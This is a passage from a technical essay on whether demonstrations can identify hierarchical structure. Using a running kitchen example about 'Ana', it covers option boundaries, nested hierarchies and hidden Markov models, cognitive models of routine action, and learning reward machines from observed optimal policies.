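Both explanations predict about 200 reversals in 1,000 turns, and they give any recorded sequence of turns the same probability. But they differ on what happens between two anticlockwise turns. Fox and colleagues' method infers boundaries as probabilities like those in the last two rows. In this example, such a probability could be 25% or 75%, depending on which of two equally good fits the algorithm found.

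The model has more free parameters than behaviour can determine. In each state, a model with two options has three free numbers: two stopping probabilities and one choice probability, since the choice probabilities sum to one. Behaviour depends only on the two probabilities of switching from one option to the other. If both are 0.2, the chance of choosing clockwise can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, with the stopping probabilities adjusted to match. The share of steps with a boundary then ranges from 40% to 62.5%. The same freedom can recur in every state, so a kitchen with 1,000 states may leave up to 1,000 numbers free.

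Recordings that start with a fresh choice can remove some of this freedom. If Ana always chose an option just before her first recorded turn, half the recordings would start clockwise under the even explanation and a quarter under the uneven one. Fox and colleagues assume that each demonstration starts with a fresh choice. Zhang and Paschalidis instead assume that an option is already running, as it would be if someone switched on the camera while Ana was stirring. In that case, half the recordings would start clockwise under both explanations. Recordings that do start with a fresh choice reveal the high-level policy only in the states where they begin.

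An algorithm can treat equivalent explanations differently. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues, 2020) encourages long-lasting options in reinforcement learning by limiting the number of switches. The count goes up whenever an option stops, even if the next option is the same. In some experiments the limit was two switches in a sequence of eight steps. Suppose Ana makes eight anticlockwise turns in a row. Under the even explanation, 76% of the probability of this sequence comes from histories with at most two boundaries, compared with only 1.3% under the uneven one. The limit therefore strongly favours the even explanation, although no recording of her stirring could distinguish the two.

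### What a third option adds

With three or more options, the switching probabilities usually determine both the stopping probabilities and the high-level policy. Suppose Ana sometimes taps the spoon on the cup as well, which also leaves the scene unchanged, and her switching probabilities are as follows.

| Current option | To clockwise | To anticlockwise | To tapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | | 0.12 | 0.08 |
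| Anticlockwise | 0.25 | | 0.10 |
| Tapping | 0.30 | 0.18 | |

To leave "stir clockwise", Ana must first stop it, so both numbers in the first row contain the same stopping probability. It cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{K(\text{anticlockwise}\mid\text{clockwise})}{K(\text{tapping}\mid\text{clockwise})}=\frac{h(\text{anticlockwise})}{h(\text{tapping})}=\frac{0.12}{0.08}=\frac32$$

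The second row likewise gives a ratio of 5 to 2 between the chances of choosing clockwise and tapping. Since the three chances sum to one, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each switching probability by the chance of choosing its destination then gives stopping probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. This method fails with only two options, because each row has just one entry and a ratio needs two.

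In general, $k$ options have $2k-1$ free numbers in each state and $k(k-1)$ switching probabilities. For three options that is five numbers and six probabilities, so the probabilities must satisfy a constraint. The product of the probabilities for going round the three options in one direction must equal the product for going round in the other. Here, both products are 0.0036. If they differed, no high-level policy and stopping probabilities could explain the switches, and the observer would have to reject the model. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) avoids the issue by adopting an earlier proposal to drop the stopping function and train one network to choose the next option from the state and the previous option. Such a network can learn the switching probabilities whether or not they satisfy the constraint, but it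 does not represent boundaries separately.

The calculation also needs at least two options that sometimes stop in the state in question. This often fails when each option has its own subgoal. Suppose that at the tap only "fill the kettle" can stop, and that Ana continues with it half the time, switches to "rinse the mug" with probability 0.3 and switches to "fetch the tea" with probability 0.2. These probabilities would result if she stopped filling half the time and never immediately chose it again, but also if she stopped every time and chose it again half the time. Adding more options that never stop at the tap would not help. Assuming that every option always stops at its subgoal would remove the ambiguity, but the data do not establish that assumption.

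Other restrictions work in the same way. *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023) fits a model in which all options share one stopping probability in each state. With two options, that probability is the sum of the two switching probabilities. For Ana's stirring it is 0.4, which selects the even explanation. Zhang and Paschalidis test their algorithm on a row of four states, using a three-parameter model with one option heading for each end. In the two middle states both options stop with the same probability, so behaviour there again determines the stopping and choice probabilities.

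All of this takes the switching probabilities as known, but an observer has to infer them from the actions. This is possible under some conditions for an ordinary hidden Markov model, where the probabilities don't depend on a changing scene. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines these probabilities, up to relabelling of the hidden states, if the number of hidden states is known and two further conditions hold. The matrix of switching probabilities must have full rank, which means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The hidden states' distributions of observations must also be linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others.

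Independence is impossible if there are more options than actions. But *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) gives a version that requires only that the distributions differ, once the hidden states have settled into their long-run frequencies. This version needs $2k+1$ consecutive observations for $k$ hidden states, or 13 for six options. Ana's two-option stirring meets the stricter conditions, so the observer can learn its switching probabilities exactly without knowing where the boundaries are.

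### Other changes that leave behaviour the same

An observer can also split an option into copies. Suppose we replace "stir anticlockwise" with two options that have the same policy and stopping probability. We can divide the original option's chance of being chosen between them in any proportion. Ana's turns keep the same probabilities, but the explanation now includes switches between the copies that nobody could see. With enough copies, almost every boundary becomes a switch to a "different" option. A copy doesn't help in the way the tapping option did, because we can't tell from the recordings how often Ana switches to it.

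Options with different policies can sometimes be merged without changing behaviour. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) shows this by constructing hidden Markov models with different numbers of hidden states but the same distribution of observations. The merged states have different distributions over observations but the same probabilities for the next hidden state. The same is true of options that always stop after one step, since the next choice then doesn't depend on which of them was running. Only their average policy affects the recorded behaviour. So without an assumption about switching or policies, the data may not even determine how many options there are.

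Explanations can also differ where the demonstrations provide no evidence. "Stir clockwise" must have some policy for the garden, but if Ana never goes there, any policy fits the recordings equally well. Giammarino and Paschalidis compute their fit from sums over only the states and actions that appear in the demonstrations. The same can happen in states that Ana does visit. If she is at the sink only while filling the kettle, the recordings don't constrain what the option "see to the mug" would make her do there. And if no option ever stops halfway across the kitchen, the high-level policy there could be anything.

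These freedoms allow two extreme explanations of any behaviour that depends only on the current state. In the first, a single option whose policy is Ana's ordinary policy runs for the whole demonstration, so the high-level policy makes no choices after the start. In the second, every option stops after one step. Each action has its own option, such as "step right" or "step up", and the high-level policy chooses among them with the probabilities in Ana's ordinary policy. Both explanations give her actions the same distribution, even though the first has no boundaries after the start and the second has one at every step.

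When every option lasts one step, many sets of options can fit the same data. Suppose Ana starts with the kettle on half her mornings and with the mug on the other half. The high-level policy might choose with equal probability between an option that always starts with the kettle and one that always starts with the mug. The two options could also start with the kettle 80% and 20% of the time, and Ana would still start with it on half her mornings. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves a similar result for recordings that show states but not actions. With data from only one demonstrator, the distribution of next states can generally be decomposed into hidden actions and their effects in several ways, which differ by more than the actions' labels.

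Both extremes also occur in practice. Chen and colleagues warn that a learned hierarchy may collapse into one policy for the whole task. *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018) reports inferred options that stopped too readily to be useful for longer stretches.

But the extremes can't match behaviour that depends on more than the current state. If Ana chose the direction of each turn of the spoon by coin toss, the chance of ten clockwise turns in a row would be about 0.1%. Under the two-option explanations, which start with either direction half the time, it is 6.7%. Her tendency to repeat the same direction is therefore evidence that something persists from one turn to the next. Whether that something is an option depends on how the observer describes the scene. If the state includes the direction in which the tea is swirling, a single policy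 that repeats this direction 80% of the time fits equally well and has no boundaries between options.

### Should only changes of option count?

One could reply that choosing the same option again shouldn't count as a boundary. If we count only changes of option, Ana's recording has boundaries only at the reversals, and the even and uneven explanations give the same boundaries.

Statisticians have a similar convention for hidden semi-Markov models, which give each hidden state an explicit distribution of durations. Johnson and Willsky (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, exclude transitions from a state to itself because otherwise these distributions would not describe how long the state actually lasts. On the recording, for example, Ana makes an average of five turns before reversing, but no option in either explanation has that average duration. In the even explanation,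 an option lasts 2.5 turns on average. In the uneven one, "stir clockwise" lasts 3.75 turns and "stir anticlockwise" lasts 1.25.

Under the convention, the chance of leaving option $o$ is $1-K(o\mid o,s)$, and dividing the probabilities of switching to other options by this chance gives the distribution over where Ana goes next. For a chain with constant chances of leaving, *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives the same relation in the other direction, from chances of leaving and destinations to an ordinary hidden Markov model. With $k$ options, there are $k$ chances of leaving and $k(k-2)$ free numbers for the destinations. The total, $k(k-1)$, equals the number of switching probabilities, so $K$ determines them all. The convention therefore removes both the two-option ambiguity and the one at the tap.

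It does so by giving up a distinction that could matter elsewhere. Suppose a friend asks Ana to choose clockwise the next time she makes a choice. If she is stirring anticlockwise, the chance that she changes direction at the next turn is 40% under the even explanation and 80% under the uneven one. So an observer can ignore the difference only if they just want to predict her usual stirring.

The convention also does not remove the other ambiguities. A switch between two copies of an option still counts as a change. We could rule out copies by requiring options to have different policies, but the policies might differ only in states that Ana never visits. Single-option and one-step explanations remain possible, and they still give different numbers of changes.

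Ana walked across the tiles by going right twice and then up twice, and visited no tile more than once. We could cut her walk at any of three places, so there are eight ways to divide it into pieces. In each case, we can give every piece its own option, whose policy takes the recorded action on each tile in that piece. Each option stops with certainty at the end of its piece, and the high-level policy then chooses the next one. All eight explanations give the walk a probability of 1, and in each of them the option changes at every boundary. The corner is no longer special, because an option's policy can include the turn. A walk without repeated states can be cut in as many ways as there are lists of subgoals for a shortest route of the same length.

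We might try a stricter rule, under which a change of option counts only if Ana would have acted differently had the old option continued. If we cut the walk at the corner, the change counts if the first option would have taken her further right, but not if it would have turned her upwards anyway. But in this explanation the first option always stops when she reaches the corner, so the recordings contain no actions she took there under that option.

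## Does adding levels of nesting enlarge the set of equivalent explanations?

So far, each boundary in Ana's recordings has ended a single option. But if "boil the water" contains "fill the kettle" and "heat the kettle", the observer also has to decide which boundaries end only the smaller option and which end both. Ambiguity therefore grows with depth, as long as the observer still permits every explanation that was permitted before. However, a deep hierarchy that has to reuse a few parts can leave less ambiguity than a flat explanation with many parts.

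### Counting nested segmentations

A demonstration of $T$ steps has $T-1$ gaps between steps. With one level, each gap either is or isn't a boundary, so there are $2^{T-1}$ segmentations. With several levels, a larger option can stop only when the smaller option inside it stops, so a boundary at a coarse level is also a boundary at every finer level. We can therefore describe a nested segmentation by labeling each gap with the coarsest level at which it is a boundary, or "none" if it isn't a boundary at any level. With $L$ levels, each gap has $L+1$ possible labels, so there are $(L+1)^{T-1}$ segmentations.

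| Levels | Ana's four-step walk | A demonstration of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 512 |
| 2 | 27 | 19,683 |
| 3 | 64 | 262,144 |

These counts include segmentations in which levels coincide, such as the 512 of the 19,683 two-level segmentations that have the same boundaries at both levels. A stricter count uses bracketings, in which every group has at least two members and no group appears twice. Three steps have only three bracketings, because we can group the first two steps, the last two or neither. The two-level formula gives nine segmentations for three steps, three for each bracketing. Ten steps have 103,049 bracketings of any depth, fewer than the 262,144 three-level segmentations. Depth still matters, because only 511 of the 103,049 remain if groups can't contain other groups.

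The candidate segmentations are equivalent if we can find options for each that predict the same behaviour. We can do this for every segmentation of Ana's walk across the tiles, because she takes the same path every time and never visits a tile twice, and because we have not restricted her options. As in the flat case, each piece can have its own option, so all 27 two-level segmentations give the walk a probability of 1.

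Restricting the options rules out some segmentations. Suppose Ana makes ten turns of the spoon and reverses direction three times. If each of her smallest options turns the spoon in only one direction, every reversal must be a boundary at some level. This leaves 64 segmentations with one level, 5,832 with two and 110,592 with three. But when options stop at random, a single explanation can give some probability to all of these segmentations, so they are not rival explanations. Comparing explanations of random behaviour therefore requires an argument that doesn't rely on counting segmentations.

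### Adding a level without changing the predictions

Adding a new option at the top turns any explanation with $L$ levels into one with $L+1$ levels. If this option never stops and chooses among the options below it with the same probabilities as the old high-level policy, Ana's actions keep their probabilities.

We can also add a level at the bottom, with a one-step option for each action. An option that previously opened the tap with probability 0.7 now chooses the one-step option "open the tap" with probability 0.7. These two additions reuse the extreme explanations described earlier, which Fox and colleagues also discuss. A new level in the middle also works if each option gets a parent that starts it and stops when it stops.

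Permitting more depth therefore can't shrink the equivalence class. Different explanations with $L$ levels remain different after we add the option at the top, because removing it gives back the original. So the equivalent explanations with $L+1$ levels include a copy of each one with $L$ levels.

An observer could declare such empty levels harmless, but a new level can also add ambiguity that is harder to dismiss. Suppose Ana has two larger options while she stirs, "dissolve the sugar" and "cool the tea". Whenever a smaller option stops, the larger option may stop too, in which case she chooses a larger option afresh. Both larger options then choose between clockwise and anticlockwise with equal probability. Her turns have the same probabilities as before, however likely each larger option is to stop and however likely she is to choose it. This adds three free numbers to the one that the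 flat explanation already had. The explanations can disagree completely about how much of her time she spends cooling the tea. (The set of reward machines that fit a demonstration can also grow when the observer permits one more node.)

### Turning a nested explanation into a flat one

At any moment, Ana is following one option at each level. She might be filling the kettle as part of boiling the water, which is part of making tea. We can call this list a stack. With $m$ options at each of $L$ levels, there are at most $m^L$ stacks, or 27 for three levels of three options. If we treat each stack as a single option with the policy of its lowest member, the explanation becomes flat. Its predictions don't change, because the chance of each next stack depends only on the current stack and the scene.

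This construction comes from work on hidden Markov models. In *The Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model*, Fine, Singer and Tishby (1998) introduced a version in which each hidden state can be a smaller model of the same kind. A state at the bottom produces a single observation. A higher state activates one of the states inside it, which may activate another, and control returns to the higher state when those states finish. They note in passing that an ordinary single-level model can represent every such hierarchy, but without the multi-level structure they use to analyse text and handwriting.

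Murphy and Paskin (2001), in *Linear Time Inference in Hierarchical HMMs*, convert a hierarchical HMM into a flat one by creating one flat state for every possible stack. In their example, a sequence either begins with *a* and ends with *b*, or begins with *c* and ends with *d*. The hierarchy uses the same smaller model in both cases to produce the run of *x*'s and *y*'s in between. The flat version needs two copies of that model, because with only one, its states would not record how the sequence began, and the sequence could end with the wrong letter.

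The conversion requires the choice of the next option to depend on which option just stopped, which ordinary flat options don't allow. Suppose Ana has two larger options at the mug. "Mix the tea" chooses equally between stirring clockwise and anticlockwise, and "clean the spoon" chooses equally between tapping it and wiping it. When a smaller option stops, the larger one continues with probability 0.9. Otherwise it stops too, and Ana chooses between the two larger options with equal probability. If she has just stopped stirring clockwise, she stirs anticlockwise next with probability $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.475$ and taps the spoon with probability $0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.025$, so anticlockwise is 19 times as likely as tapping. If she has just stopped wiping the spoon, tapping is 19 times as likely as anticlockwise.

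Four flat options can't produce this pattern if the high-level policy depends only on the scene, because the ratio between anticlockwise and tapping would have to be the same in both cases. They can if the policy may also depend on which option has just stopped. Murphy and Paskin draw the same distinction between their hierarchical hidden Markov model, in which the next state within a level can depend on the previous one, and a hierarchy of options, which has no such dependence. Whether a nested explanation has a flat equivalent therefore depends on whether the observer allows the flat one this kind of memory.

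Heller, Teh and Görür (2009), in *Infinite Hierarchical Hidden Markov Models*, say that the structure of these hierarchies is hard to learn partly because of their "inherent non-identifiability". Their model allows infinitely many levels rather than fixing the depth. A level can change state only when the level below it does, and then only with a certain probability. In any finite recording, all the levels above some point never change state, so they behave like options that never stop.

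The number of levels the model uses depends partly on these probabilities. If each is 0.8, a state at level 10 lasts about nine steps on average and a state at level 31 lasts about 1,000. The model therefore tends to use about 30 levels for a recording of 1,000 steps, even before the recording's content has any influence. When Heller and colleagues generated sequences with this setting, the number of levels grew with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

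They also tested how well the model predicted the next number in sequences that alternately rose and fell. It gave the correct number an average probability of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a flat model and 0.30 for models with two to four levels. Adding a second level therefore improved on their flat model, but four levels did no better than two. A flat explanation is still possible, because a flat model with a state for every stack would make the same predictions as the nested one. On a recording of Handel's "Hallelujah" chorus, their model used only one level.

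### When a deep hierarchy leaves less freedom

If flat explanations can fit the same behaviour as deep ones, depth may not be the main source of ambiguity. A flat explanation with many options can fit behaviour that a deep hierarchy with a few shared parts cannot.

Suppose again that there are three levels of three options, and that each larger option can call any of the three at the level below. In each state, the hierarchy has 23 free numbers: nine stopping probabilities, 12 for the larger options' choices and two for the top-level policy. The flat version has 27 options and, if it can switch freely between them, 27 × 26 = 702 free switching probabilities. The hierarchy can therefore produce only a small part of what the flat model permits.

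The same recordings can therefore rule out the hierarchy and still be consistent with the flat model. Suppose Ana decides to make tea or coffee and sticks to her choice, but always puts sugar in the empty mug first. If both tasks share one "add sugar" option, whose policy depends only on the scene, she must be equally likely to use a packet in both. If recordings show that she uses a packet on 80% of tea mornings and 20% of coffee mornings, this explanation is wrong, but a flat explanation with separate options for "sugar for tea" and "sugar for coffee" can still fit.

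This doesn't contradict the argument about adding levels, which assumed that every explanation permitted before remained available. An observer who replaces all flat explanations with deep ones that share their parts adds depth but loses flexibility, so the equivalence class may shrink or even become empty.

### Which grammars can the data identify?

Research on grammar offers a more systematic test. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and those into smaller phrases, much as nested options divide a demonstration. In *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) ask whether an observer who saw only the words could determine a grammar from an unlimited number of sentences.

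In the most general model that Hsu and colleagues consider, each phrase has one of $k$ hidden types. A phrase with more than one word divides into two parts, and its type determines the probability of each pair of types for those parts. The type of a single-word phrase determines the probability of each word. All tree shapes are equally likely. Hsu and colleagues call a model identifiable if its equivalence classes are finite, except at a set of parameter values that has probability zero. This definition allows for relabelling the types, but it could also leave a finite number of solutions that differ in other ways.

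To test a model, Hsu and colleagues choose parameter values at random and calculate how each observable probability would respond to a small change in each parameter. The results form the Jacobian matrix. If its rank equals the number of parameters, every small change of parameters has some observable effect. If the rank is lower, the parameters can change together without affecting anything observable, so infinitely many grammars are equivalent. They prove that a random choice of parameters gives the correct answer with probability 1.

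The table compares their results when there are at least as many different words as hidden types or states. For three types or states, the third column shows the free parameters that describe how a phrase divides or how one hidden state follows another.

| Model | Structure | Free numbers | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General grammar | The types of the two parts can depend on each other | 24 | No, for sentences of three, four or five words |
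| Grammar with independent parts | The parts' types are independent, given the whole phrase | 12 | Yes, from three words |
| Grammar with independent and identical parts | Both parts also follow the same probabilities | 6 | Yes, from three words |
| Hidden Markov model | Flat sequence of hidden states | 6 | Yes, from three words |

All three grammars permit the same trees, so they have the same depth, but they differ in how freely a phrase can divide. Hsu and colleagues believe that the general grammar is unidentifiable at every sentence length, but they checked the full distribution only for sentences of three to five words. Identifying the restricted grammars requires longer sentences when the vocabulary has fewer words than there are types. With a two-word vocabulary and three types, the sentences must be at least five words long.

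The paper warns against judging identifiability by counting parameters. With two-word sentences, the most restricted grammar can have more observable probabilities than parameters and still be unidentifiable, because some of the probabilities carry the same information. So the earlier comparison of 23 numbers with 702 shows that the hierarchy is less flexible, but not that recordings would determine its 23 numbers.

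The restrictions are also assumptions, and an observer who isn't sure they hold may still face many equivalent grammars, because every restricted grammar is a special case of the general one. Options differ from these grammars, since an option can have any number of parts and its choices can depend on the scene.

### Making coffee without a hierarchy

Psychologists have debated a similar question about everyday routines. Many of their models represent each familiar routine, such as adding sugar, with a separate unit called a schema, and schemas for larger tasks activate schemas for smaller ones. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a neural network without such units to make coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen.

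At each step, the network received a description of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and produced an action. Its 50 hidden units had recurrent connections, which carried information from one step to the next. The network learned four versions of the coffee task, with sugar added before or after cream and taken from a packet or a bowl. It also learned two versions of the tea task, which had the same sugar-adding steps but no cream. Botvinick and Plaut trained it to produce the correct next action over 20,000 passes through the examples. The examples included 267 single steps showing actions that would make sense in various situations.

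In 300 test runs, the trained network made no errors. It had to keep track of which drink it was making while adding sugar from a packet, because the objects and actions in that step were identical for tea and coffee. In effect, the network had separate hidden-unit states for "sugar in tea" and "sugar in coffee", as a flattened hierarchy would, but the two states had most of their pattern in common.

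Botvinick and Plaut argue that this overlap also helps with tasks that are not strictly hierarchical. They imagine a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A hierarchical model with one sugar schema can't vary the amount by customer, while a model with several schemas doesn't capture what the routines have in common. After retraining, the network performed all three versions without errors.

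The network shows that hierarchically organised behaviour doesn't require a hierarchy inside the person or machine that produces it. No one could use error-free recordings of the trained tasks to tell the network from a schema hierarchy that produced the same sequences with the same frequencies, so both sides of the debate studied errors.

Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's hidden units to imitate distraction. At low levels of noise, errors mostly occurred where one subtask ended and another began. The subtasks usually remained intact but came at the wrong time. The network might add sugar twice, leave it out, or add cream to tea. People's diaries of their own slips show similar patterns, including a tendency to drift from a rarer task into a more common one. The network's odds of adding cream to tea rose from 0.02 when it had practised tea five times as often as coffee,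 to 0.07 when it had practised them equally, and to 0.15 when it had practised coffee five times as often.

Cooper and Shallice's 2000 hierarchical model of coffee-making can also produce many of these slips. Botvinick and Plaut object that it needed different kinds of damage to produce different errors, and that without special additions it did not make the error of repeating a whole subtask after doing others in between.

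The network also led to a new prediction. Its patterns for "cream after sugar" and "cream before sugar" were most alike in the middle of adding cream, so a disturbance there could most easily make it lose the information about whether it had added sugar. The error would appear only when the network selected the next subtask. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. As predicted, people made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than after those at the end.

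In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice compared the network with their own model and ran further simulations. They reported theoretical and empirical problems with the network and argued for explicit schemas and goals that play a causal role in behaviour. In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut replied that the critics had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental problems with the theory. In *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006), Cooper and Shallice rejected this and questioned the adjustments Botvinick and Plaut had made to the network.

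Later work did not all favour the network. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments that challenge an account based only on learned associations between steps. People readily adapted their routines to new circumstances, and their choices depended on more than how often actions had occurred together. But Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, agree that people make more errors at the transitions between subsequences, so that pattern alone doesn't show which side is right.

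Errors and interruptions can rule out some models that would fit normal behaviour equally well, but not every hierarchy. If we permit options with memory, we can treat the whole network as one option that never stops and place it inside a larger one. This hierarchy would make the same errors as the network after the same interruptions. To exclude it, an observer would have to require that each level contribute something of its own to the behaviour.

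### Learning several levels from demonstrations

Fox and colleagues' method, Discovery of Deep Options, learns a hierarchy from the bottom up. Learning all the levels together would be difficult because the number of combinations of higher options grows exponentially with depth. The method starts with the smallest options and replaces everything above them with a simple rule, such as choosing each option with equal probability. It adjusts the options' policies and stopping probabilities to increase the likelihood of the demonstrations. It then treats the learned options as additional actions and repeats the process to find larger options.

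The equal-probability rule removes some of the ambiguity by assumption. If Ana reverses the direction of her spoon 20% of the time and chooses each direction with equal probability at a boundary, both options must stop with probability 0.4. The method would therefore favour the even explanation over the uneven one.

Fox and colleagues tested two levels of options in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent had to collect apples that appeared in random places. Their method learned four options at each level from 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Two of the lower-level options moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms, and the other two moved it from side to side. Each higher-level option combined these movements to take the agent to a particular room.

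The evidence for the second level was that it helped a new agent learn. With either one or two levels of options, an agent received about as much reward after 1,000 rounds of practice as an agent without options received after 5,000, and two levels gave a significant further benefit over one. But this doesn't show that the demonstrator had two levels. Its policy was flat, because the demonstrations came from value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the best action in each state without using options.

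The other experiments did not test a second level of options. In five Atari games, the researchers used one level and chose the number of options that gave the best performance. The options sped up learning in four of them. In recordings of eight surgeons doing training exercises with a surgical robot, 72% of the inferred boundaries had exactly one expert-marked boundary within a 300-millisecond window, compared with 14% for random guesses. This is evidence that the boundaries correspond to steps that experts recognise, but it doesn't show whether those steps belong to larger ones. The measure also doesn't penalise the method for missing boundaries that the experts marked.

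Even with one level, the options depended on how the method started. In a simulated building with two rooms, one run found an option for going from the left room to the right and another for going back. When the researchers first clustered the demonstrated states and actions, the method instead found one option for going from either room to the centre and another for going from the centre into either room.

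## What can be recovered when the task is written as a reward machine?

Options are hard to recover partly because they can stop at random, and recordings don't show when they do. A reward machine, by contrast, moves from one stage of a task to the next only when a particular event occurs, such as the kettle coming to the boil. An observer who can see the events then has to work out only how many stages there are and which events connect them. For some tasks, the demonstrator's behaviour is enough to determine both, but only if the observer knows far more about that behaviour than a few recordings could show.

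### Keeping track of a patrol

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the example of a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. The rooms form a 4-by-4 grid of cells. The robot can move in four directions and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Each cell is labelled with its room's letter, and the reward machine responds to that label each time the robot enters or stays in the cell.

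The stages of a reward machine are called nodes, to distinguish them from the states of the environment. The patrol machine has the nodes "A next", "B next", "C next" and "D next". Event A moves it from "A next" to "B next", event B moves it to "C next", and so on round the circuit. Any other event leaves the node unchanged. If the robot spends three steps in room A and then enters B and C, the events are A, A, A, B, C, and the machine ends at "D next". Each transition also has a reward, which might be 1 for completing a round and 0 otherwise.

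The cell and the node together determine the reward for entering room D. The cell alone is not enough, because the reward also depends on where the robot has already been. We can treat each pair of a cell and a node as a single state in a larger Markov decision process, called the product of the machine and the environment. The patrol has 16 × 4 = 64 such pairs, although 16 never occur. For example, the robot can't be in room A while the machine is still waiting for A. In the product, the robot follows an ordinary policy. In a given cell of room A, it heads for B, C or D, depending on the node.

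The observer sees the cells, labels and actions, but not the nodes or the rewards.

### When do two machines count as the same?

Shehab and colleagues summarise everything such an observer could learn in a "prefix tree policy", which gives the probability of each action in each cell after each possible sequence of events. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if the optimal behaviour for both has the same prefix tree policy, where "optimal" again means maximising total reward plus a bonus for random choices. Policy equivalence is therefore observational equivalence for this kind of data. A minimal machine has the fewest nodes of any machine in its equivalence class.

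Machines in the same class can differ in more than their labels. For example, adding a stage for the door Ana must pass through to reach the kettle produces an equivalent machine. The minimal machine leaves out this stage, whether or not Ana cares about the door.

Rewards remain ambiguous too, even when we know all the nodes and transitions. A potential that assigns a number to each node, as it did to each state of Ana's kitchen, can shift reward between stages without changing behaviour. We also can't tell from behaviour whether the rewards vary at random. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that machines with the same expected reward at every step lead to the same optimal policy. A patrol that always gives a reward of 1 per round therefore has the same optimal policy as one that gives 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin.

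### From differences in behaviour to nodes

The robot's past affects its choices only through the current node. So if it behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For example, the robot may be in the same cell of room A after the histories (A), (A, B, A) and (A, B, C, A). It will head for B after the first, C after the second and D after the third, so the machine must have at least three nodes.

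If the robot behaves differently after two histories, they must have led to different nodes. But if it behaves the same way, they may have led to the same node or to different nodes with the same policy, so the data can never prove that two histories led to the same node.

Shehab and colleagues collect every pair of histories, up to a chosen length, that must end at different nodes given the robot's behaviour. They use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values meeting a list of constraints. Each yes-or-no variable stands for a possible transition, such as "event B leads from node 2 to node 3". The constraints require each event to lead from each node to exactly one node, and each collected pair of histories to end at different nodes. The search starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution. Once the search has found the nodes and transitions,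 a standard inverse reinforcement learning method finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

An optional constraint makes repeated events have no further effect, so the robot can stay in room A for any length of time without changing the stage. With four nodes and four events, there are about 4.3 billion possible sets of transitions, and this constraint alone reduces them to about 2.8 million. The behaviour then eliminates all but six, which are the true machine with its three non-starting nodes numbered in different orders. In this example the constraint mainly saved time, reducing the number of history pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7.0 seconds to 0.8.

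Three nodes would not be enough. In each room, the robot behaves in three different ways depending on the stage, so a three-node machine would need one node for each behavior. Staying in room A doesn't change the robot's behavior, so event A could not move the machine out of any of its three nodes. The same is true of B, C and D, so the machine could never leave its starting node.

### How long do the histories have to be?

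A machine that fits all short histories might still fail on longer ones. But Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has $|S|$ states and the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, the behaviour after all histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ events is enough to find a policy-equivalent machine.

For the proof, we suppose that a proposed machine fits all histories up to this length but fails on a longer pair, meaning that the robot behaves differently after the two histories but the proposed machine puts both at the same node. We run the true and proposed machines side by side and record the environment state, the true node and the proposed node at each step. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations, so any longer history must reach some combination twice. We can cut out everything between the two occurrences, and the shortened history will still end with the same state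 and the same two nodes.

Repeating this step brings both histories within the limit. The shortened histories reach the same true nodes as before, so the robot still behaves differently after them. They also reach the same proposed nodes as before, so the proposed machine still treats them alike. But the solver's constraints already included this short pair, so the solver could not have accepted the machine.

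In practice, much shorter histories were sufficient.

| Task | States | Nodes allowed | Sufficient length | Length used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | True machine, up to relabelling |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | True machine, up to relabelling |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | True machine, up to relabelling |
| Stack blocks, avoiding one arrangement | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 machines |
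| Stack blocks, avoiding one arrangement | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | One smaller machine, up to relabelling |

The required length can change with the environment even when the machine stays the same. With the hallway added, the robot has to cross it between rooms, so the shortest history that leads to "D next" has five events instead of three.

An observer can stop before the guaranteed length if all the remaining machines are policy-equivalent and the true machine has no more nodes than the solver allowed, because the true machine must then be among the solutions. But the observer has to know the maximum number of nodes from a source other than the demonstrations. A robot that reversed the order of its patrol after 100 rounds would match every shorter recording of the ordinary patrol, and only a limit on the number of nodes rules it out.

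### A correct answer that is not the true machine

The last two rows of the table come from a task in which a robot rearranges three coloured blocks in three piles. At each step it moves the top block from one pile to another. It has to build arrangement *a* and then *b*, without passing through a forbidden arrangement *d*. The true machine has four nodes: the start, "*a* built", success and failure. After success the robot receives a reward of 1 for ever. If it passes through *d*, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing.

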